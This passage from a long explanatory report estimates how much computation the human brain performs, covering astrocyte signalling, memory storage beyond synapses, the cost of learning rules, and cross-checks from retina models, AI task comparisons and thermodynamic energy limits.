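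The method did not remove every copy of the receptor's gene. In the cells it reached, the amount of intact gene fell by 46% in neurons and 37% in astrocytes. Because the reduction was larger in neurons, incomplete removal can't easily explain why only the change in astrocytes mattered. In a separate test, the team used a molecular tool that cut the astrocytes' calcium response by 75%. Norepinephrine then weakened the synapses by 4.8%, about a fifth of its normal effect.

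As in the fish, the astrocytes' signal depended on ATP turning into adenosine. In the mice, adenosine made the sending neuron less likely to release neurotransmitter. When the team used light to make norepinephrine fibers fire once per second, a rate within their normal range, the synapses weakened within 20 seconds and recovered within two minutes of the light going off.

In the fly study, Kevin Guttenplan and colleagues applied the insect equivalents of norepinephrine to a dissected brain. Astrocytes that had not responded to other neurotransmitters began responding to all of them, according to Quanta Magazine. If human astrocytes work this way, a model could often ignore their responses to individual synapses when arousal is low. Janelia, the research campus where Ahrens works, says only that humans may have a similar pathway.

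### The dispute over natural release

Neuroscientists have disagreed for decades about whether astrocytes release transmitters under normal conditions. Many experiments activated the cells artificially or used tissue outside the body, and either could cause a release that never happens in a healthy animal. The review *Potential and Realized Impact of Astroglia Ca2+ Dynamics* argues that convincing evidence has to combine imaging of astrocyte calcium in an awake, behaving animal with a genetic change that disrupts the calcium signal only in astrocytes, and has to show that this disruption alters neural activity or behavior.

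The fish experiments come close to this standard. Chen and colleagues imaged calcium during behavior. They also gave astrocytes alone a pump that removes calcium, which shortened the fish's periods of passivity. The mouse experiments have the genetic precision but used brain slices.

Results from one brain region may not apply to another. According to *Extracellular ATP/adenosine dynamics in the brain*, a 2024 review, researchers still need to test the idea that ATP comes mainly from astrocytes. The review cites recordings from the basal forebrain, a region involved in sleep, in which adenosine depended on the activity of neurons and not on calcium-driven release from astrocytes. Anthony Zador, one of the neuroscientists Carlsmith interviewed, did not think glia were important to the brain's computing at all. The newer experiments make that position harder to defend for changes in arousal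 and effort, but they provide little evidence about language, planning or object recognition.

### Astrocytes that take part in a memory

Researchers have also linked small groups of astrocytes to particular memories, identifying the cells with Fos, a gene that becomes active in some cells after an experience. According to the review *Astrocyte-Mediated Plasticity*, Williamson, Kwon and colleagues found that learning activated Fos in about 2% to 4% of astrocytes in the mouse hippocampus. Later, artificially activating those astrocytes made the mice recall the experience in a different setting, while deleting Fos from astrocytes disrupted learning and recall.

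Dewa, Kaseda and colleagues (2025), in *The astrocytic ensemble acts as a multiday trace to stabilize memory*, looked for such cells across about 80% of the mouse brain. They gave mice three foot shocks in a familiar chamber and returned them to it a day later. The number of astrocytes with active Fos hardly changed after the shocks but rose in many regions after the return visit, especially in the amygdala, which is important for fear. This seems to contradict the earlier result from the hippocampus. Dewa and colleagues attribute the difference to novelty, because the mice in the earlier study had not had time to get used to the chamber. When they gave shocks to mice that were new to the chamber, they also saw widespread astrocyte activation.

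They propose that the first experience makes some astrocytes produce more norepinephrine receptors over the following day. If the animal then relives the experience, norepinephrine and signals from nearby neurons arrive together and activate Fos, which helps stabilize the memory. Interfering with the astrocytes' signals changed how stable and precise the memories were.

This gives astrocytes a role in memory without implying much computation. The human brain has perhaps 17 to 34 billion astrocytes. Updating 1,000 values in each of them every second, at one operation per value, would take only 2e13 to 3e13 FLOP/s. Changes that develop over hours need far fewer updates.

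### Models of what astrocytes could compute

Some theorists have asked what astrocytes could contribute if their signals were faster or more detailed than anyone has shown. Kozachkov, Kastanenka and Krotov (2023), in *Building transformers from neurons and astrocytes*, built a model circuit that approximates a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer processes text in pieces called tokens. Its central operation, attention, combines information from all the tokens, giving more weight to those that are more relevant to the current one:

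output for token t = Σᵢ vᵢ exp(kᵢ·qₜ) / Σⱼ exp(kⱼ·qₜ)

Here vᵢ is the information that token i supplies, and the product of kᵢ and qₜ measures how relevant token i is to token t. Dividing by the sum in the denominator makes the weights add up to one. A synapse can't easily do this division, because the sum depends on every token and a synapse has access only to local signals. In the model, an astrocyte's arms respond to the activity of many neurons and average their calcium levels. This average represents the sum, and the astrocyte divides the strength of all its synapses by it.

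The team tested the circuit with weights from a small language model, ALBERT, and the first 200 words of their own abstract. With enough neurons, the simulated astrocyte's signal closely matched the sums that ALBERT computes. But they also designed a version in which an inhibitory neuron does the division, so a brain could in principle do the same computation without astrocytes, although researchers dispute whether inhibition can divide in this way. The astrocyte version also needs connections from neurons to astrocytes that change as each token arrives, and nobody has observed such changes in less than a second.

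Even if the brain works this way, the astrocyte adds little arithmetic. Suppose each of 1,000 neurons connects to the same 100 others. Passing signals through those 100,000 synapses takes about 200,000 FLOP, at one multiplication and one addition each. Computing the astrocyte's shared value takes about 2,000 more, and dividing the 100 outputs by it takes another 100, an increase of about 1%.

*Neuron-Astrocyte Associative Memory* (Kozachkov, Slotine and Krotov, 2023) has very different implications for the budget. It models an associative memory, a network that can recover a complete pattern from part of it, such as a whole image from one with missing patches. The model's N neurons have N² synapses, each wrapped by one arm of an astrocyte. The arms influence one another, so the state of one synapse can affect distant ones. The network can store about N³ memories using about 2N² synapses and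 arms, so the number of memories per component grows in proportion to N. In an earlier design that used only neurons, that number stayed constant as the network grew.

This advantage comes from a very large number of internal connections. To reach N³ memories, every arm must connect to every other arm. The memories are stored in the adjustable strengths of these connections, which number about N⁴. Kozachkov and colleagues show that if each arm has only r connections, the network can store about rN memories. If r is small and fixed, capacity grows no faster than in an ordinary network.

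The simulations stored and recovered small images, which shows that the mathematics works but not that astrocytes do this. Calcium diffuses between neighboring parts of a cell, and it is unknown whether an astrocyte can maintain separate, adjustable channels between all its arms. The model predicts that blocking calcium diffusion within astrocytes should severely impair recall, which experiments could test.

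### How many glia there are

The estimated number of glia fell as evidence for glial signaling grew. Textbooks long gave a ratio of ten glial cells to every neuron, but better counting methods put it at about one to one for the whole human brain. The old figure still appears in print. *From Stress to Substance Use Disorders*, published in December 2025, gives a ratio of about ten to one for astrocytes alone.

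If every glial cell required as much computation as a neuron, ten glia per neuron would raise the brain's total elevenfold, while one per neuron would only double it. In an interview with Carlsmith, Konrad Kording also put the effect of glia at a factor of two, which he considered minor next to the other uncertainties.

The ratio of glia to neurons differs even between neighboring layers of the cortex. *Layer-specific cellular composition of mouse primary somatosensory and human temporal cortex* found about five glial cells per neuron in the top layer of human temporal cortex, but only one for every two neurons in the layer below. Across species, a higher ratio does not reliably go with greater intelligence. *Human astrocytes* gives 1.4 glia per neuron for the human cortex and 0.4 for the rat's, but also says glia make up 80% of the cells in elephant and whale brains. *All brains are made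 of this* found that average neuron size predicts the ratio well across species and brain regions. Larger neurons probably need more support, so the number of glia may reflect maintenance more than computation.

### What astrocytes would add

Astrocytes make up about 20% to 40% of glia. That share of the brain's 84 billion non-neuronal cells is 17 to 34 billion astrocytes, or 0.2 to 0.4 per neuron. If an astrocyte requires as much computation as a neuron, the brain's estimated total rises by 20% to 40%, or at most 0.15 orders of magnitude.

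An astrocyte may warrant a larger share of the compute budget than a neuron because it touches more synapses. The usual estimate is 270,000 to 2 million synapses per human astrocyte, which is hard to reconcile with the cell counts. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* reports averages of 4.8 billion astrocytes in the neocortex (nearly all of the cortex) for women and 7.8 billion for men. Astrocyte territories hardly overlap, so if the cells share 1.5e14 cortical synapses, each has only about 19,000 to 31,000. Multiplying the number of astrocytes by 2 million would overstate the number of synapses about a hundredfold, so it is safer to start from the number of synapses.

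If astrocytes cover all of the brain's 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, and each needs one update per second at 1 FLOP, they add 1e14 to 1e15 FLOP/s. Coverage is probably lower, since astrocytes wrap at most about 60% of synapses in the hippocampus, but this changes the result by less than a factor of two. Other assumptions matter much more:

| What a computer tracks | Calculation | Added FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
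| One calcium level per astrocyte | 1.7e10 to 3.4e10 astrocytes × 10 updates per second × 10 FLOP | 2e12 to 3e12 |
| As much per astrocyte as per neuron | 20% to 40% of 1e15 | 2e14 to 4e14 |
| One value per synapse, updated slowly | 1e14 to 1e15 synapses × 1 update per second × 1 FLOP | 1e14 to 1e15 |
| One value per synapse, updated quickly | 1e14 to 1e15 synapses × 10 updates per second × 10 FLOP | 1e16 to 1e17 |
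| Adjustable links between all arms of each astrocyte, cortex only | 3.6e18 links × 1 update per second × 2 FLOP | 7e18 |

The top row is closest to what experiments on fish and mice have shown, but the computer would also have to apply each astrocyte's signal to its synapses. If the signal scales all those synapses by the same factor, as one study found in the hypothalamus, this takes one extra multiplication per arriving spike, or 1e13 to 1e15 FLOP/s in total.

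The fourth row allows for responses as fast as the 120 milliseconds some experiments have measured, at every synapse all the time. A program that updated each value only when a spike arrived would need a tenth to a hundredth of the compute. The last row applies the memory model to astrocytes with about 24,000 synapses each. This would raise Carlsmith's central estimate of 1e15 several thousandfold, but it depends on connections nobody has observed.

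Other glia seem unlikely to change these totals much. Certain precursor cells receive synapses from neurons and can produce spikes, but they make up only 2% to 8% of cells in the cortex. The glia that make myelin, the insulation around axons, also respond to neural activity, but changes in myelin are mainly relevant to learning.

Carlsmith also argues from energy use that glia add little. A 2012 study by Zhu and colleagues estimated that a non-neuronal cell uses about 3% as much energy as a neuron. If glia did more of the brain's information processing than neurons, they would be doing it with far less energy, and we would expect evolution to have produced many more glia than neurons. If computation were proportional to energy use, all non-neuronal cells together would add only about 3%.

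The 3% figure assumes that each type of cell uses about the same energy in gray matter, which contains most of the synapses, as in white matter, which is largely axons. An astrocyte surrounded by active synapses could easily use more energy than one among axons. The figure is also an average over several kinds of glial cell. If astrocytes were only 20% of glial cells but accounted for all glial energy use, each would use 15% as much energy as a neuron. Energy is also a poor measure of computation, because neurons use much of theirs to pump ions after electrical signals. A cell that signals slowly with calcium avoids most of that pumping, so its low energy use does not show how many operations a computer would need to reproduce its effects.

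## Memory and learning outside the synapse

The estimates so far mostly leave out the changes a brain makes to itself as it learns. Neuroscientists have mainly looked for those changes at synapses. Synaptic plasticity is a lasting change in the strength of a connection between neurons, or the growth or loss of one. Experience can also cause nonsynaptic plasticity, a lasting change in something else, such as how readily a neuron fires or how fast its axon carries spikes. Some researchers think neurons also store memories in molecules.

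### The case for synapses, and its gaps

Several experiments support the view that synapses store memories. In 2014 Sadegh Nabavi and colleagues created a fear memory, switched it off and brought it back by using light to strengthen and weaken synapses in the amygdala. In *The molecular memory code and synaptic plasticity*, Gershman (2022) objects that such results do not show where the memory is stored. If neurons stored it elsewhere but needed synapses to act on it, weakening the synapses would look just like forgetting.

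Synapses also seem too short-lived to hold a memory for decades. Gershman cites a study in which most of the spines (the small bumps on dendrites where synapses sit) in auditory cortex were replaced within three weeks. But Carlsmith cites one in which adult mice lost and regrew only 3% to 5% of their cortical spines in two weeks. Some of the difference may come from how researchers opened the skull. Gershman accepts that models can explain how memories survive ordinary turnover, for instance through rehearsal or by being spread over several synapses. He finds hibernation harder to explain, because ground squirrels lose 50% to 65% of their synapses, regrow them within two hours of waking, and apparently still remember some of what they had learned.

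In 2015 Tomás Ryan and colleagues gave rodents a drug that stops cells from making proteins, which kept synapses from strengthening after a fearful experience. The animals seemed to have forgotten it, but when the team used light to activate the neurons involved, the fear returned. The information had survived without the usual strengthening, possibly in molecules or in the pattern of connections between neurons.

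### Excitability and the choice of neurons

A neuron's excitability, or how easily input makes it fire, depends on the ion channels in its membrane. In 1973 Charles Woody and P. Black-Cleworth showed that after animals had learned to blink at a signal, the motor cortex neurons that controlled the blink needed less current to fire.

Excitability also affects which neurons take part in a memory. *Writing the Engram* (Tarulli, Toscano‐Rivalta et al., 2025) reviews experiments in which researchers raised the level of CREB, a protein that switches genes on, in some neurons of the amygdala. Those neurons were more likely to help store a new fear memory, probably because they had become more excitable. Silencing them before a test impaired recall.

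Researchers have more recently looked for the cause of such differences in how a cell packs its DNA. The review describes an experiment in which Santoni and colleagues gave some neurons in mice extra copies of an enzyme that loosens this packing. Those neurons became more excitable and joined the memory more often, and the mice remembered better for up to eight days. Two other teams altered chemical marks on DNA or its packing proteins in the hippocampus. This changed which neurons joined a memory but did not increase their number.

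Not every experiment finds the expected difference in excitability. *Early changes in the properties of CA3 engram cells* reports that three hours after mice learned to fear a place, the neurons that had been active during learning were no more excitable than their neighbors. They may never have been more excitable, or the difference may have faded. In the dentate gyrus, a nearby region, recalling a memory makes neurons remove certain potassium channels from their membranes, which raises their excitability for only about an hour, according to the review *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward*.

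Excitability therefore looks more like a way of selecting neurons than a way of storing what the animal learned. Simulating changes in it also takes little computation. A computer that adjusted one firing threshold in each of 1e11 neurons every second, at 10 FLOP per adjustment, would need 1e12 FLOP/s, a thousandth of Carlsmith's central estimate.

### Myelin and the matrix around neurons

Myelin makes spikes travel faster, so a change in myelin changes when spikes arrive. A computer can represent the effect as a delay for each axon, and adjusting a delay over days takes almost no arithmetic. Carlsmith mentions myelin only as an example of other changes that might matter.

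The extracellular matrix, a mesh of proteins and sugars between brain cells, forms dense nets around some neurons and limits how much their synapses can change. In 2013 the biochemist Roger Tsien proposed that the pattern of holes in these nets might store very old memories. The nets would have to last a long time to do this, so a computer simulating the brain would rarely have to update them.

### A neuron that learns a time interval

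The best evidence that a neuron can learn something other than a connection strength comes from the cerebellum. Purkinje cells there fire spontaneously 40 to 80 times a second, and the firing of some of them suppresses blinking. If a signal always comes a fixed time before a threat to the eye, these cells learn to pause, and the animal blinks just in time. In the standard explanation, the timing comes from outside the cell. Different input fibers become active at different delays after the signal, and the Purkinje cell weakens the synapses that were active just before the threat.

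Johansson, Jirenhed and colleagues (2014), in *Memory trace and timing mechanism localized to cerebellar Purkinje cells*, tested this in ferrets by stimulating the input fibers directly with evenly spaced pulses, which carried no information about how much time had passed. They then stimulated the climbing fiber, which normally signals the threat. The Purkinje cells still learned to pause at the right time.

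In *Quantitative properties of the creation and activation of a cell-intrinsic duration-encoding engram*, Gallistel, Johansson and colleagues (2022) analyzed 22 cells from this experiment one trial at a time. The nine cells that had learned an interval of 150 milliseconds began firing again at about that time, even though the input pulses continued for another 150 milliseconds. The pause in firing was usually a single long gap that began abruptly. It was the same whether the pulses lasted 20 milliseconds or several hundred, so the first pulse seems to start a timer that later pulses don't affect. A drug that blocked inhibition from neighboring cells did not prevent the pause, but blocking one type of glutamate receptor did.

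Critics have suggested that the electrodes also sent spikes backward along the fibers, and that other cells then supplied the timing. Gallistel and colleagues found no route for this in the known wiring. Their argument is good, but it assumes the wiring diagram is complete. The recordings also come from a single group, at Lund University.

A timer inside the cell could still be at the synapse. *A biochemical mechanism for time-encoding memory formation within individual synapses* (Mandwal, Orlandi and colleagues, 2021) presents a model in which chemical reactions within each synapse learn the interval. Wherever the timer is, the cell has learned a duration, which a single synaptic weight does not represent.

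A Purkinje cell that learns when to end a pause in its firing stores little information. The end of the pause typically varies by about 22% from trial to trial. Animals can learn to blink at intervals from about 0.1 to 2 seconds, a range that contains about 15 steps of 22%, or just under 4 bits. This is close to Bartol's estimate for one synapse, and a Purkinje cell has about 200,000 synapses from parallel fibers alone. The timer would also need little arithmetic. Counting down every millisecond at 2 FLOP per step takes 2,000 FLOP/s, so if all 1e11 neurons ran such a timer constantly, they would add 2e14 FLOP/s.

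### RNA from trained sea slugs

Bédécarrats, Chen and colleagues (2018) reported in *RNA from Trained Aplysia Can Induce an Epigenetic Engram for Long-Term Sensitization* that injecting RNA from trained sea slugs into untrained ones prolonged a reflex. The slug, *Aplysia*, pulls in its siphon when something touches it. After two days of electric shocks to the tail, trained animals kept the siphon in for an average of 56 seconds after a light touch, compared with about one second for untrained ones. The team extracted RNA, the molecule that cells copy from DNA, from the nervous systems of both groups and injected it into slugs that had never been shocked. A day later, the seven slugs given RNA from trained animals withdrew the siphon for an average of 38 seconds, compared with 5 seconds for the seven given RNA from untrained animals. The person timing the reflex did not know which treatment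 each slug had received.

A drug that stops cells from adding methyl groups to DNA abolished the effect. The team also bathed separate neurons in the RNA. Sensory neurons fired about 57% more spikes in response to the same current. The average strength of synapses did not change significantly, although 5 of 32 became much stronger.

The review *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* calls this the strongest challenge so far to the synaptic theory. It challenges the claim that only synapses can carry a lasting effect of experience, but the groups were small and the memory was very simple. A slug that has become more reactive has not learned anything about a particular place, time or object. RNA that makes sensory neurons more excitable could produce much of the effect without encoding that kind of information.

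Similar claims also have a poor record. In the 1960s and 1970s, researchers ran hundreds of experiments that tried to transfer memories between rodents, and about half succeeded, by one count that Gershman cites. He thinks scientists dismissed the work too quickly. He also describes a 2021 experiment by Rebecca Moore and colleagues in which roundworms that ate the remains of trained worms learned to avoid a harmful bacterium. The team traced the effect to one small RNA. That memory is more specific than a slug's heightened reflex, but an RNA linked to one bacterium is much more limited than a code that could store anything an animal might learn.

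### Gallistel's argument about numbers

The cognitive scientist Charles Randy Gallistel gives a more general reason to look for memory inside the cell. In *The physical basis of memory* (2021), he argues that the brain stores facts, many of them quantities such as distances and durations, and that synapses are poorly suited to storing them. The brain must be able to read a number to calculate with it. A stronger synapse makes one neuron more likely to activate another, which records that two things go together but not the distance or time between them.

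His main example is a desert ant that wanders for up to a kilometer and then heads straight home. To do this, it must keep a running total of its position, which it updates about a million times in an hour at 1 millimeter per step. Each of the two coordinates needs about 21 bits. RNA is a chain of four kinds of unit, so each unit can hold 2 bits and a chain of 11 is enough for one coordinate. Adding a unit uses one molecule of ATP, the cell's energy supply, so writing both coordinates would take about 22. Sending a spike and recycling the neurotransmitter uses about 100 million. Even if the ant rewrote both chains after every step, it would use about 22 million ATP molecules in an hour, less than a single spike uses.

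By the same figures, cells would build RNA too slowly to keep up with the ant's steps. They add 10 to 100 units per second, so a chain of 11 takes between a tenth of a second and a second. An ant that takes a million steps in an hour takes about 280 per second, so it would take 30 to 300 more steps before the chain was finished. RNA could record where the food was, but something faster would have to keep the running total.

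Ryan has made a different objection to molecular storage, although his own experiment is part of the evidence against storage in synaptic strength. In *BI 127 Tomás Ryan*, an episode of the podcast Brain Inspired, he said that if a molecule held the memory, the brain would need a way to find the right cells. A pattern of connections does not have this problem, because activity in some of the cells spreads to the others. *The Synaptic Theory of Memory* defends the standard view. It agrees that molecular changes underlie memory but argues that they take effect at the synapse. *The Demise of the Synapse As the Locus of Memory* accepts the case against synaptic plasticity but acknowledges that there is no coherent alternative.

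Artificial networks also weaken the claim that connection strengths cannot store numbers. Training can store the distance between two cities in a language model by changing its weights. No single weight contains the distance, but the network as a whole can produce it. This does not show that brains work the same way, but it means that Gallistel's argument has to rest on efficiency and on experiments like those with Purkinje cells, rather than on what connections can do in principle.

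Gershman suggests that molecules in the cell store a model of how the world produces what the animal senses, and that synapses store a quick method for inferring the causes of what it senses. This theory would explain why both molecular and synaptic changes affect behavior, but nobody has identified the molecules.

### What a learning rule costs

An estimate of the brain's computational power has to allow for learning, wherever the brain stores what it learns. Neuroscientists do not agree on how the brain learns, so Carlsmith collected figures for how much compute several candidate learning rules would need. The table applies these figures to his estimate of 1e13 to 1e15 spikes arriving at synapses per second, on the assumption that a static network (one that does not learn) needs 1 FLOP per spike.

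| Learning rule | Cost | Added FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Hebbian | 3 to 5 FLOP per update, one update per spike | 3e13 to 5e15 |
| Gradient descent | About 2 times a static network in total | 1e13 to 1e15 |
| Synapses with many internal variables | Perhaps 2 to 30 times a static network in total | 1e13 to 3e16 |

Under a Hebbian rule, a synapse changes according to the activity of the two neurons it joins, sometimes together with a signal such as reward. Gradient descent, the usual method for training artificial networks, works backward from an error to find how much each weight contributed to it. This backward pass takes about as much arithmetic as running the network forward, so it roughly doubles the total arithmetic.

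The third kind of rule gives each synapse several hidden variables that change at different speeds, so that new learning does not quickly erase old memories. Carlsmith's range for this kind of rule is very uncertain. In one test, the program took only 1.5 to 2 times as long to run after researchers added 30 variables per synapse.

All these figures fall within Carlsmith's range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s, though he considered learning one of his largest uncertainties. The totals depend on the estimate for ordinary signaling. If ordinary signaling takes 1e17 FLOP/s, the top of his range, a factor of 30 brings the total to 3e18.

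Learning in dendrites does not have to cost more per update. In one rule that von Hünerbein and colleagues review, a dendrite learns to predict the activity of its own cell body:

change in weight ∝ [φ(u) − φ(v*)] × r

Here φ(u) is the activity of the cell body, φ(v*) is the activity predicted from the dendrite's voltage, and r is the firing rate of the presynaptic neuron. A computer can calculate the difference in brackets once for the whole dendrite. Each synapse then takes about three operations: multiply by r, multiply by a learning rate, and add the result to the weight. Updating once per spike takes as little computation as a Hebbian rule. Updating all 1e14 to 1e15 synapses every millisecond takes 3e17 to 3e18 FLOP/s.

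### Slow changes and ion channels

Most of the changes that store memories are slow, so they should take little computation. If people replace 3% to 5% of their synapses every two weeks, as the adult mice did with their spines, that is roughly 2 million to 40 million synapses per second. Even at a million FLOP per replacement, this adds at most 4e13 FLOP/s.

Carlsmith acknowledges a weakness in the argument, which is that a change can be rare even when the process that determines it runs all the time. A synapse might change its strength once a day, but only after tracking its calcium level from one millisecond to the next. Some synaptic changes depend on timing differences of a few milliseconds between spikes.

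Suppose each of 1e11 neurons has 1,000 internal variables, such as the concentrations of different molecules, and a computer updates each variable once a second with one operation. The total is 1e14 operations per second, or 10% of Carlsmith's central estimate. The table shows how the total changes under other assumptions.

| Internal variables per neuron | Updates | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
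| 1,000 | Once an hour | 3e10 |
| 1,000 | Once a second | 1e14 |
| 1,000, each affected by all the others | Once a second | 1e17 |
| 1,000 | Every millisecond | 1e17 |
| 1 million | Once a second | 1e17 |
| 1 million | Every millisecond | 1e20 |

A thousand variables add little to the estimate unless they change quickly or all affect one another. The neuroscientist Upinder Bhalla has suggested that the chemistry in a neuron performs about a million "computations per second", which would give 1e17 operations per second for the brain if each computation took one operation. That would be a hundred times Carlsmith's central estimate, but a computer would need to reproduce all of this chemistry only if the brain's abilities depended on it.

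Konrad Kording told Carlsmith that the brain may learn by adjusting ion channels as well as synapses, which could mean many more variables because channels far outnumber synapses. The compute required depends on how finely a neuron can adjust its channels. The rat neuron model that Beniaguev and colleagues used has 12 types of channel, and a human neuron may have about 25 dendritic regions that act independently. If learning sets the amount of each type in each region, there are 300 adjustable values per neuron, or 3e13 in the brain, which is fewer than the number of synapses. If it instead adjusts 100 separate channels for every synapse, there are 1e16 to 1e17 values, and updating each once a second at 1 FLOP takes 1e16 to 1e17 FLOP/s. The neuron would then need a way to send each channel its own correction, which is much more demanding than making more or fewer channels of a given type.

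### Storage without operations

Claims about molecular memory are mainly about storage rather than operations per second. If every neuron kept a strand of RNA a million units long, at 2 bits per unit, the brain would hold 25,000 terabytes in RNA, compared with 100 to 1,000 terabytes in its synapses at one byte each. A computer matching the brain would then need at least 25 times as much memory, but hardly any more FLOP/s if neurons rarely read or rewrote the strands. At the fastest rate Gallistel gives, 100 units per second, 1e11 neurons each writing one strand would perform only 1e13 steps per second in total.

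Gallistel also proposes that molecular machinery in the cell calculates with the stored numbers. If each machine takes 100 steps per second and each step counts as one operation, every neuron would need 100 machines working constantly to match Carlsmith's 1e15 FLOP/s, and 10,000 to reach 1e17. Cells have room for that many. But the work Gallistel cites for such machinery is a theory of how RNA could compute, and the findings from Purkinje cells and sea slugs don't provide evidence of computation on that scale.

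## Checks that do not depend on how neurons work

The estimates so far all depend on a judgment about which details of a cell a computer has to reproduce. Researchers have tried to avoid this by comparing part of the brain with a program that does a similar job, by working out how much computation the brain's energy could support, and by measuring the signaling along its connections. Language models now allow a further comparison. These checks are rough, but they are useful for challenging the highest estimates, such as the 2e21 FLOP/s needed to imitate every neuron with a convolutional network.

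### A program in place of the retina

The retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, is one of the best understood parts of the nervous system. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, compared it with programs for robot vision. About a million nerve fibers leave the retina, and each reports edges or movement in its own patch of the image about ten times a second. Robot programs needed about 100 instructions for each such detection:

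1e6 fibers × 10 detections per second × 100 instructions = 1e9 instructions per second

Moravec took the brain to be 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gave 1e14 instructions per second for the whole brain. That is 1,000 per second for each neuron, which he conceded was probably too few to simulate one. His figure was for efficient programs that do the work of groups of about a thousand neurons without modeling individual neurons.

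The result depends heavily on how one scales up from the retina to the whole brain. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalls that he first scaled by the number of neurons and got 1e13. Carlsmith cites a larger estimate of the retina's size. With that estimate, the brain is only about 4,000 times as large as the retina, and the total is 4e12. Scaling by synapses gives 1e14 to 1e15. The retina also does more than Moravec counted. It anticipates where a moving object will be, signals when an expected flash fails to appear, and adapts to huge changes in brightness.

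Neuroscientists have since trained artificial networks to predict the spikes that the retina sends to the brain. In 2019, a convolutional network built by Maheswaranathan and colleagues predicted how salamander cells respond to natural scenes with a correlation above 0.7, compared with about 0.8 for the cells' own consistency. In 2017, a recurrent network, which carries information forward in time, built by Batty and colleagues captured about 80% of the explainable variation in primate cells. Carlsmith estimates that these networks need about 1e7 and 1e8 FLOP/s per fiber, respectively, compared with Moravec's 1,000 instructions. Scaling up from these estimates gives 1e16 to 1e20 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

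Much of that increase may come from the choice of network. The convolutional network takes about 2e10 FLOP/s whether it predicts one cell or 2,500, because nearly all the arithmetic is in layers the cells share. Carlsmith's figure of 1e7 assumes 2,500 cells. For the recurrent network he assumed no sharing, so 1e8 may be far too high. He also points out that an image classifier can process ten 224-by-224-pixel pictures per second with about 1e10 FLOP/s, half what the convolutional network uses for a 50-by-50 patch. Predicting spikes seems to take much more arithmetic than extracting useful information from a picture.

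Even these networks need far less computation than the highest brain estimates imply. If the brain needed 2e21 FLOP/s and the retina's share were proportional to its volume, each fiber would account for 2e10 to 5e11 FLOP/s, at least 200 times what the recurrent network uses.

The retina may not be typical of the brain, however. It may do less computation than the same volume of cortex, because it has less feedback and fewer connections, probably learns less, and has to let light through. Moravec argued the opposite, that evolution has probably packed more computation into the retina than into average brain tissue because vision is so important. Several of the retina experts Carlsmith interviewed were fairly sympathetic to scaling up from the retina to the whole brain, but nobody has measured how much computation a given volume of each tissue does.

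### Programs for seeing, listening and translating

In a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, Eric Drexler applied the same idea to tasks that the cortex performs. He took a neural network that did a task about as well as people, calculated the FLOP/s it needed to work at human speed, and divided the result by the share of the brain's activity that the task might take.

| Task | Network | FLOP/s at human speed | Assumed share of brain | Implied FLOP/s for whole brain |
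|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying ten images per second | Google's Inception | 1e10 | 0.1% | 1e13 |
| Transcribing speech | Baidu's Deep Speech 2 | 1e9 | 0.1% | 1e12 |
| Translating one sentence per second | Google's translation system | 1e11 | 1% | 1e13 |

Drexler concluded that a machine with 1e15 FLOP/s, which cost about $150,000 in 2017, probably equals or exceeds the brain in raw capacity. The shares of the brain he assigns to each task are his own judgments, and he invites readers to substitute theirs. If the brain needed 1e21 FLOP/s, translation at 1e11 FLOP/s would use one ten-billionth of its capacity, the equivalent of about nine neurons. His shares would therefore have to be wrong by an enormous factor to support the highest brain estimates.

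The weakness of this method is that a program and a brain region never do quite the same job. Carlsmith compares the problem to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow replaces. The visual cortex does much more than classify images. In mice, for example, its activity also reflects the animal's movements. Cadena and colleagues recorded from 307 neurons in the primary visual cortex of monkeys, and in only about half of them did the picture on the screen explain more than 15% of the variation in firing. Measuring energy use does not reveal what share of the brain's work a task accounts for either. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025), a brain working on a task uses only about 5% more energy than a resting one.

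Drexler's examples were also tasks that machines could already do in 2017, and these may be the ones that need the least computation. Carlsmith tried to allow for this by multiplying the FLOP/s of an image classifier by 10 to 1,000 to cover its shortcomings compared with human vision. He also assumed that image classification took as little as 0.3% of the visual cortex. This gave 1e13 to 3e17 FLOP/s for the whole brain. He admits that the factor of 1,000 was little more than a guess. A program that located objects as well as naming them needed 300 times as much computation as the classifier. The comparison therefore offers some support for estimates below 1e17, but the margin of error is several orders of magnitude.

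### What 20 watts can pay for

The brain runs on about 20 watts, and physics limits what a computer can do with that much power. When a computer erases a bit, two possible states become one. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow the total disorder to fall, so the computer must release some heat. The physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the minimum in 1961. It is k × T × ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvins. At body temperature, 310 kelvins, this comes to:

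1.38e-23 × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3e-21 joules per bit

20 watts ÷ 3e-21 joules ≈ 7e21 bits per second

*Energetics of the brain and AI* (Sandberg 2016) gives 1.6e22, apparently because it uses a base-10 logarithm instead of a natural one. Both figures round to about 1e22.

Landauer's limit applies to erasing bits, and a FLOP erases several. Adding or multiplying two 8-bit numbers to produce a third erases at least 8 bits, so a computer with the brain's power supply and temperature could perform at most about 1e21 such operations per second. Standard digital multiplication circuits also erase intermediate results, about 512 bits per 8-bit multiplication, which lowers the maximum to about 1e19 per second.

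None of these figures is a strict limit on the FLOP/s needed to match a brain. In principle, a machine can compute without erasing anything if it keeps enough information to reconstruct its inputs. A physical process can also be much harder to simulate than its energy use suggests, which is why Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for tracking single molecules could be as high as 1e43. The limit gives an upper bound only if each useful step in the brain erases at least one bit, or releases at least as much heat as erasing one would, and one FLOP is enough to reproduce such a step.

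Carlsmith found these assumptions plausible, mainly because neurons use far more energy than the theoretical minimum. A computer that avoided erasing bits would need extremely precise, nearly frictionless parts, but the brain is warm and noisy and relies on molecules drifting through fluid. *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) calculates that the energy of one spike would be enough to erase 7.8 billion bits at the theoretical minimum. Paul Christiano roughly estimates that a spike conveys about 10 bits.

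Measurements in insects suggest the same conclusion. *Brain activity and cognition* reports that processing one bit of visual information in a blowfly takes about 5e-14 joules, roughly 17 million times the Landauer minimum. If every bit processed in the human brain took that much energy, the brain's 20 watts would support about 4e14 bits per second. The energy used per bit varies widely between cells, so this figure is only an illustration, but it is in the same range as the number of spikes arriving at synapses each second.

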